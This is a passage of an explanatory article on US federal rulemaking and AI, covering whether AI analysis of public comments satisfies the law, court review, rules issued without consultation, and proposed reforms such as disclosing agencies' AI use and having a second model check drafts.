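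The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider relevant comments but does not specify who must read them. HHS states that the law requires manual review of all of them. The tax agency's lawyers have not yet decided whether analysing comments with AI is enough. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

Agencies can reasonably argue that a model's summary of the comments can be enough. Agency heads almost never read the comments themselves. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about fees at stockyards, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyse it first. In *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1978), the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to rulemaking. It accepted that commissioners could rely on staff summaries, but warned that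 a summary could distort the comments so badly that relying on it would be unlawful. If a model summarises more accurately than a contractor, it is hard to see why only the contractor's summary should be lawful.

One reply is that a subordinate can explain what they did. Lauren McFerran, who directs the AFL-CIO's technology institute, told Government Executive that advanced AI is a "black box", which could be a problem for a court that has to review an agency's reasoning. A contractor's thinking isn't fully open to inspection either, and courts rarely question officials about theirs. But a contractor can tell a supervisor why they put a letter in a certain pile, whereas a model's explanation of its choice may not describe what produced that choice.

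Another reply is that considering an objection means thinking about whether it is right, not just processing the text. This is close to Aida's argument about replies and to the objection to rubber-stamping that Ascher and Lewis raised in Notice & Comment.

Former officials have given similar warnings. Bridget Dooling, who used to work in the White House office that reviews regulations, spoke at an event where participants argued that relying too heavily on AI could lead to poor decisions and lawsuits (Government Executive, 2025). Betsy Southerland, a former science director in the EPA's water office, spoke to Bloomberg Law about the legal risks of using AI in government decisions, according to the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff.

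A court may be able to avoid the question. If a model misses a significant comment and the agency never answers it, the agency can lose under existing law, as it could if a person had missed it. If the published reply answers the comment properly, a challenger will struggle to prove that nobody read it. The question matters most when a reply sounds adequate but a person who understood the comment would have changed the rule.

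Commenters would first need to know that the agency had used AI. Student Defense (2025), a legal group that represents students, sued the Education Department for records on whether and how it analyses public comments with AI. The case is about disclosure, so winning it would not settle what counts as considering a comment. If another case raises that question, Skerry expects an agency might have to explain how its tool was designed, what instructions staff gave it and how they checked the results. Some agencies may not know enough about their tools to do so. Notice & Comment also published an argument that courts need information about how a model was trained, and that the standard rules for buying commercial products are badly suited to obtaining it.

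AI could also help an agency ignore comments on purpose. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to decide, in fewer than 120 characters each, whether humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Government Executive that officials could just as easily tell a model to delete every comment that mentions race or gender. No evidence has emerged that an agency has done this. It would probably be illegal, and it would be hard to detect unless someone noticed that the agency had answered none of those comments.

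### Why agencies fix some errors and defend others

Even when officials understand that a comment is right, they still have to decide whether to change the rule. Most want to issue a rule that works, and they can easily accept a correction that has no drawbacks for them. But other corrections would delay the rule, weaken the case for it or embarrass the people who wrote it.

A simple calculation shows how the courts affect this decision. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will sue over a rule, a 30 per cent chance that the agency would then lose because of a particular error, and that losing would cost it three years:

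expected delay = 0.5 × 0.3 × 36 months = 5.4 months

An agency that cared only about time would fix the error if this took two months, but not if it required a new round of comments that took a year. If the error harms nobody who could sue, as when a tax rule lets people pay too little, the expected delay from lawsuits is zero and the agency has no legal reason to fix it.

This may help explain why agencies correct a figure more readily than they change a rule's design. It also partly fits the case of the endangerment finding, where the EPA dropped a report it would have struggled to defend but kept the repeal.

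The number of objections seems to matter less. Fan and Yao found that the EPA revised 62 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter had opposed and 68 per cent of those that at least one had supported. The difference could be due to chance, and some obligations were in both groups. If opposition alone led the agency to make changes, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

Well-organised commenters did not obviously get larger changes either. Fan and Yao examined 115 heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had kept in some revised form. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 obligations where the agency had only polished the wording, and on 57 of the 100 where it had changed what companies must do. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred which commenters were organisations from the titles of the comments. They also don't measure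 how many of the changes corrected a mistake.

### What court review adds

Few rules reach a judge, so court review influences agencies mostly through the threat of it. When a court finds that an agency ignored a serious objection, it can strike down the rule or leave it in force while the agency tries again. Judges usually weigh how serious the flaw is against how disruptive striking down the rule would be. In the boiler case, the D.C. Circuit first gave the department another chance and then struck down the rule.

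Neither remedy corrects the error directly, because a court does not calculate the right gas price. It can only make the agency explain its figure or start again. An agency that lost because it explained its figure poorly may return with the same figure and a better explanation.

AI could weaken the threat. If polished replies written by a model cut the chance of losing over the error from 30 to 10 per cent, the expected delay in the example drops from 5.4 months to 1.8. The agency then no longer saves time by making the two-month correction, even though the error is just as serious.

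But challengers can use AI too. The software that Spangher and colleagues built to link comments to replies could also help a lawyer look for significant comments that an agency failed to answer. If AI made lawsuits cheap enough to raise the chance of one from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected delay would rise again to 3.2 months, and the agency would have a reason to make the correction. It is unclear which side gains more, and small groups may still be unable to afford a lawsuit even if a chatbot does much of the research.

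### Rules issued without consultation

None of this helps if the agency never asks for comments. In a memorandum signed on 9 April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to repeal regulations they considered clearly unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without notice and comment wherever the "good cause" exception allowed it. One of the ten was *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the deciding issue was the agency's poor response to a comment.

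The administration reasoned that consultation is unnecessary when the law requires a repeal, since no comment could make an unlawful rule lawful. This is sensible if the rule is unlawful, but an agency can be wrong about that, and lawyers outside government are well placed to notice. The risk of error is greater if the agency relies on a tool like the one DOGE used on housing regulations.

On the same day, the president ordered the Energy Department to repeal a definition that limited the flow of water from showerheads. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025), he claimed that no comment period was necessary because he said so. The article lists other rules that skipped the comment period, including one that created a new immigration police force and one that ended the Agriculture Department's consideration of race and sex in awarding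 loans and grants.

Opponents have gone to court to challenge the administration's orders to speed up repeals, Government Executive reported in July 2025. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the memorandum's reasoning amounts to good cause, but earlier decisions suggest that judges may be sceptical. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that the EPA had issued without consultation to help one engine manufacturer, Navistar. The company was about to run out of the credits it needed to keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit. Competitors that had spent money on meeting the limit sued, and the court rejected the EPA's argument that the serious harm Navistar faced gave the agency good cause.

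Those competitors had lawyers and an obvious financial interest. A repeal that mainly affects people who don't know about it, such as tenants who lose a protection in a housing rule, may go unchallenged in court. Those people would also have had no comment period in which to point out a mistake, and the agency would have no comments to answer.

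## What repairs are proposed, and what would each do?

Some proposed repairs would give a more accurate count of how many people hold an opinion. Others would help someone notice a mistake, or make it harder for an agency to ignore one. The September 2026 repair of the comment counter on regulations.gov only protected the count. Marcum and Haddad explain that the General Services Administration removed a question that had let anyone who attached a file claim to comment for up to 999,999 people or organisations.

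Six larger proposals would affect different steps of error detection:

| Proposal | Step it mainly helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check that commenters are real people | Reading | Some informed people may stay silent |
| Label mass and AI-written comments | Reading | Wrong labels, and less attention to labelled comments |
| Disclose the agency's use of AI | Finding and correcting | Record-keeping and a higher risk of lawsuits |
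| Publish data, sources and code | Finding | Preparing files and protecting confidential data |
| Seek out independent reviewers | Finding | Fees and time |
| Have a different AI model check the draft | Finding, before publication | Staff time spent on false alarms |

### Checking that a real person sent the comment

A human check tests whether a person or a program is submitting a comment, while an identity check also makes the person prove who they are. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended human checks in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) and distinguished them from identity checks.

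Checking that a commenter is human takes the commenter a few seconds. Regulations.gov already has such a check, and the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. A check might have slowed the student who sent 7.7 million fake comments on net neutrality. It would not stop anyone from pasting in a letter that a chatbot wrote, and AI systems that can use a web browser may be able to pass it. The bill also doesn't specify what an agency should do with a comment that fails.

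An identity check would do more to prevent false attribution, which matters most when the comment itself is the evidence. In a statement published with the recommendations, Nina Mendelson, a senior fellow of ACUS, argues that if a wheelchair user comments on the importance of an accessibility rule, it should matter to the agency that the commenter uses a wheelchair.

But identity checks could silence people who know about errors. Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, and an engineer may reveal a flaw in her employer's test data only if nobody can trace the comment to her. A check that required American identity documents would exclude foreigners, such as an engineer in France who knows why a repair order for an Airbus plane is wrong.

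Suppose two people know about an error and would both report it, but an identity check gives each a 20 per cent chance of staying silent. The chance that nobody reports the error rises from zero to 4 per cent. If only one person knows, it rises to 20 per cent.

An agency can avoid most of this loss by checking identities only when its decision depends on them, for example by phoning the hospital manager and asking for her gas bill. ACUS says people should be able to have their names taken off comments they did not send, even after the deadline. But a forged letter can still contain a correct calculation, so if the agency relies on such a comment, ACUS wants it to keep an anonymised version in the docket.

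### Labelling mass and AI-written comments

H.R. 9643 would also require agencies to label mass comments. The bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of many identical or "substantively identical" comments from different people or organisations. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 13 July 2026.

Each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering AI-written comments, but the comments would not need a label. GAO would have two years to report on how to identify such comments, how common they are and how they affect rulemaking. The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days.

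The original text of H.R. 9643 would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment along with the number of copies. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, left this option out of a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). The committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July. According to Legis1, the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour. As of August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no later action.

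In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Comer says agencies have to manage "mostly identical computer-generated or mass comments". This description fits the 2017 campaigns better than campaigns that use chatbots. Letters rephrased by a chatbot may still be "substantively identical", but agencies that rely on near-duplicate detection would label only conventional form letters.

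The bill also lacks a clause protecting agencies' consideration of AI-written comments, though it has one for mass comments. An agency might therefore adopt a policy of paying AI-written comments less attention, although the Administrative Procedure Act would still require it to consider any relevant point in them.

Labels could be most useful to outsiders searching a docket. Randolph May, another senior fellow of ACUS, had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years. He wrote that the flood of comments in 2017 often made it "well-nigh impossible" to search for ones with relevant data.

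Grouping duplicates saves officials more time than labelling them. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, wrote that one agency used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At two minutes per comment, that cuts reading time from 10,000 hours to 1,000.

Staff may overlook a paragraph that a supporter has added to a form letter. An agency could reduce this risk by posting only the parts of a mass comment that differ from the other copies, which is one of the options ACUS suggests.

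Richard Pierce, a third senior fellow, thinks the trouble comes entirely from the mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote. If agencies convinced people that the number of comments doesn't matter, campaigns would have less reason to inflate it. Mendelson agrees that rulemaking is not a vote but thinks a large number of comments can be a warning. In the early 2000s the US Coast Guard planned zones for live-fire weapons practice on the Great Lakes and considered the risks small. It later abandoned the plan, and she argues that serious consultation would have revealed the public resistance. A more accurate count would help an agency that has misjudged how people will react, but it wouldn't reveal an error such as a wrong gas price.

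In July 2026, GAO made six recommendations about tax regulations, including that the US tax agency write procedures for mass and AI-written comments. The Treasury rejected that recommendation and three others, agreed with the intent of a fifth, and partly agreed with the sixth. GAO listed all six as open when it published them.

The ACUS recommendations are not binding, and they predate ChatGPT. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) describes a new ACUS project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI. ACUS requested public comments on the subject on 26 October, according to Marcum and Paine's analysis of comment numbers. The project is due to reach the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028.

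### Disclosing how the agency used AI

Commenters would learn little from a statement that "AI helped to draft this rule," especially once most rules carry one. The instructions that officials gave the model would be more informative. If the housing department had published the SweetREX instructions alongside any repeal based on them, readers would have known that the tool defaulted to elimination, and lawyers would have had good reason to check its claims about the statute.

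Disclosing which model the agency used would help too. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Government Executive that he worries about which systems officials choose, and singled out Grok, from Elon Musk's company, as potentially very biased. A commenter who knows the agency's model can also check the draft with a different one, which lowers the risk that both models miss the same error.

Some disclosure is already compulsory. In 2022 Congress required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, as Skerry notes. GAO consulted the tax agency's inventory and found no AI system for analysing comments on tax rules. But an inventory of systems doesn't show which rules an agency drafted with them. Skerry also cites a legal analysis in which Governing for Impact argues that the existing duty to disclose the basis of a rule extends to computer models. It is less clear that that duty covers a conversation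 with a chatbot.

Disclosure could help correct errors as well as find them. If an agency has to publish the instruction "rebut and reject all critical comments", a judge can see that its replies were not an honest attempt to consider the objections. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, who spoke on the same panel as Branch, said that a company will lose sales if it replaces its workers with AI and gets worse results, but that government faces no such check. Outsiders who can see how an agency used AI could provide a partial check.

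Agencies could object that officials need to think in private. An official who must publish every prompt may stop asking a model for the best arguments against the proposal, which is one of the most useful ways to use it. A narrower duty to publish would avoid much of this problem. It could cover the standing instructions for any system that sorts comments, summarises evidence or drafts published text, and exempt officials' exploratory questions.

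Disclosure invites lawsuits, so agencies have a reason to reveal as little as they can, and outsiders would seldom notice an omission. A disclosure rule would therefore work best on agencies that already intend to be open, unless inspectors could also examine the records.

### Publishing the data and the code

Agencies must already disclose the technical studies and data behind a proposal. The proposed repair is to publish them with a link to every source, the data in ordinary files and the code that produced the results. Someone who doubted that heating a square foot takes 30 British thermal units an hour could then change the number, rerun the 10,000 trials and see whether the boiler standard still saved money.

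A commenter who can't program could have a chatbot do this. Marcum and Haddad, both outsiders, used public code to investigate the comment counter. They compared archived copies of the file that generates the comment form and established that the General Services Administration had removed the faulty question on 4 September.

Publishing a calculation helps only if the agency has done one. In three of its recommendations, GAO asked the Treasury and the tax agency for better economic analyses, with specific estimates of costs, benefits and changes in federal revenue. The Treasury agreed with the intent of the first, on costs and benefits. It rejected the second, on revenue, saying that revenue does not guide its choices. GAO replied that in three of the four rules it examined, the agencies had used their discretion to let more taxpayers claim new benefits, which probably affects revenue. The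 third recommendation was to summarize any such estimates. The Treasury said it would consider a table of costs and benefits but would leave out revenue.

Revenue estimates would be especially useful for rules that let people pay too little tax, because courts rarely review such rules. An economist could at least challenge the estimate in a comment. Even small assumptions are worth publishing. One of the tax analyses assumed that every "qualified opportunity fund", a vehicle for investors seeking certain tax benefits, would have ten investors. Someone who manages these funds can easily judge whether that is realistic.

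Some data must stay private, such as patients' medical records or a manufacturer's sales. If agencies could use only what they could publish, they would have to ignore good studies and might make more mistakes. They could instead publish the code with artificial data and let a few approved reviewers see the original data.

Wagner's work suggests another objection, that thousands of extra files could overwhelm a small group. A short list of the assumptions that most affect the result would help. For the boiler rule, the list might have included burning hours, fuel prices and how the department assigned boilers to buildings.

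### Asking people who are likely to know

An agency can also look for informed people rather than wait for them to come forward. ACUS recommends that agencies with specific questions put them in the notice of proposed rulemaking. A question such as "What does your hospital pay for gas?" takes little effort to ask, and the hospital manager can see from it that her contract is relevant. In a separate recommendation, ACUS describes ways to consult knowledgeable people before publishing a proposal, when the agency can still easily change the basic design. That would address part of Wagner's complaint that consultation comes too late, provided the agency does not invite only industry.

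Hearings let officials ask follow-up questions. GAO watched one in July 2025 on a proposed rule about income from cloud computing. Two members of the public spoke, and five officials took notes and questioned them. One speaker warned that the rule could affect other areas of tax, including real estate investment trusts, and an official said the answers to her questions had been helpful. This was only one hearing, and GAO does not report whether the rule changed. But the officials did engage with an objection, which they might not have done if they had read only a model's summary of a letter.

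The tax agency makes these hearings harder to use than necessary. People who can't travel to Washington must join by phone, so one speaker at the 2025 hearing could not show officials the passage he was asking about. The agency makes no recording or transcript, and expects speakers to send their points in writing as well. GAO's last two recommendations were to improve remote participation and to document important comments that exist nowhere else. The Treasury rejected both, citing security, staff safety and cost. GAO replied that ordinary videoconferencing software can control what people see and produce a transcript at little or no extra cost.

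A panel of affected people could reach those who would never read a proposal. Suppose 5 per cent of hospitals have gas contracts that make the department's price estimate badly wrong for them. A random panel of 20 hospital managers would have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one from such a hospital, and a panel of 60 about a 95 per cent chance. Sixty phone calls would cost far less than years in court. Officials could ask each panel member about a few figures they know from their own work, which would answer the main objection, that members may have no time to study a rule.

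An agency would do better to commission experts to find errors in modelling. The ACUS project on comment processing will pay its consultants no more than $25,000 in total, so a careful outside review need not be expensive, although checking a large economic model could cost far more. Who picks the reviewers matters more than the price, as shown by the climate report whose authors were chosen by the energy secretary. An independent body could choose the reviewers, and the agency could publish their findings with its replies.

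Agencies could also pay for errors, as software companies pay people who report security flaws. A reward would give someone a reason to look for the mistakes that benefit industry. AI makes this idea both more promising and easier to abuse. If a report costs $1 to produce with AI and the reward is $1,000, it pays to submit any claim with a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and officials could have to check hundreds of false reports for each real error. With a $20 deposit that people lose if they are wrong, the break-even chance rises to about one in fifty:

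(1 + 20) ÷ (1,000 + 20) ≈ 2%

Even a small deposit could put off people with little money, so the agency might waive it for anyone who answers a follow-up call. Someone other than the officials who wrote the draft would also have to decide which claims are right.

### A second model before publication

Under the last proposal, an agency would give its draft to an AI model from a different company before releasing it to the public. The model would look up the references, compare the draft with the statute, rerun the calculations and argue against the main assumptions. Staff would then investigate what it found. This could save outsiders from spending time on careless mistakes, and South Africa's government might have avoided having to withdraw its draft policy.

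The check costs little to run, but staff have to deal with the false alarms. It will also miss errors that both models share, and an official who sees a clean report may trust the draft too much. Giving the second model evidence that the first did not have, such as the original studies and recent fuel bills, would help. The agency should also treat the check as preparation for consultation rather than a replacement, because no model can look up a price recorded only in a hospital's paper files.

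An agency that privately checks its draft with a second model can ignore the problems it finds. If the agency had to publish the model's objections and its own answers along with the draft, commenters could concentrate on the weak answers, and a court could see which problems the agency had known about before it invited public comment.
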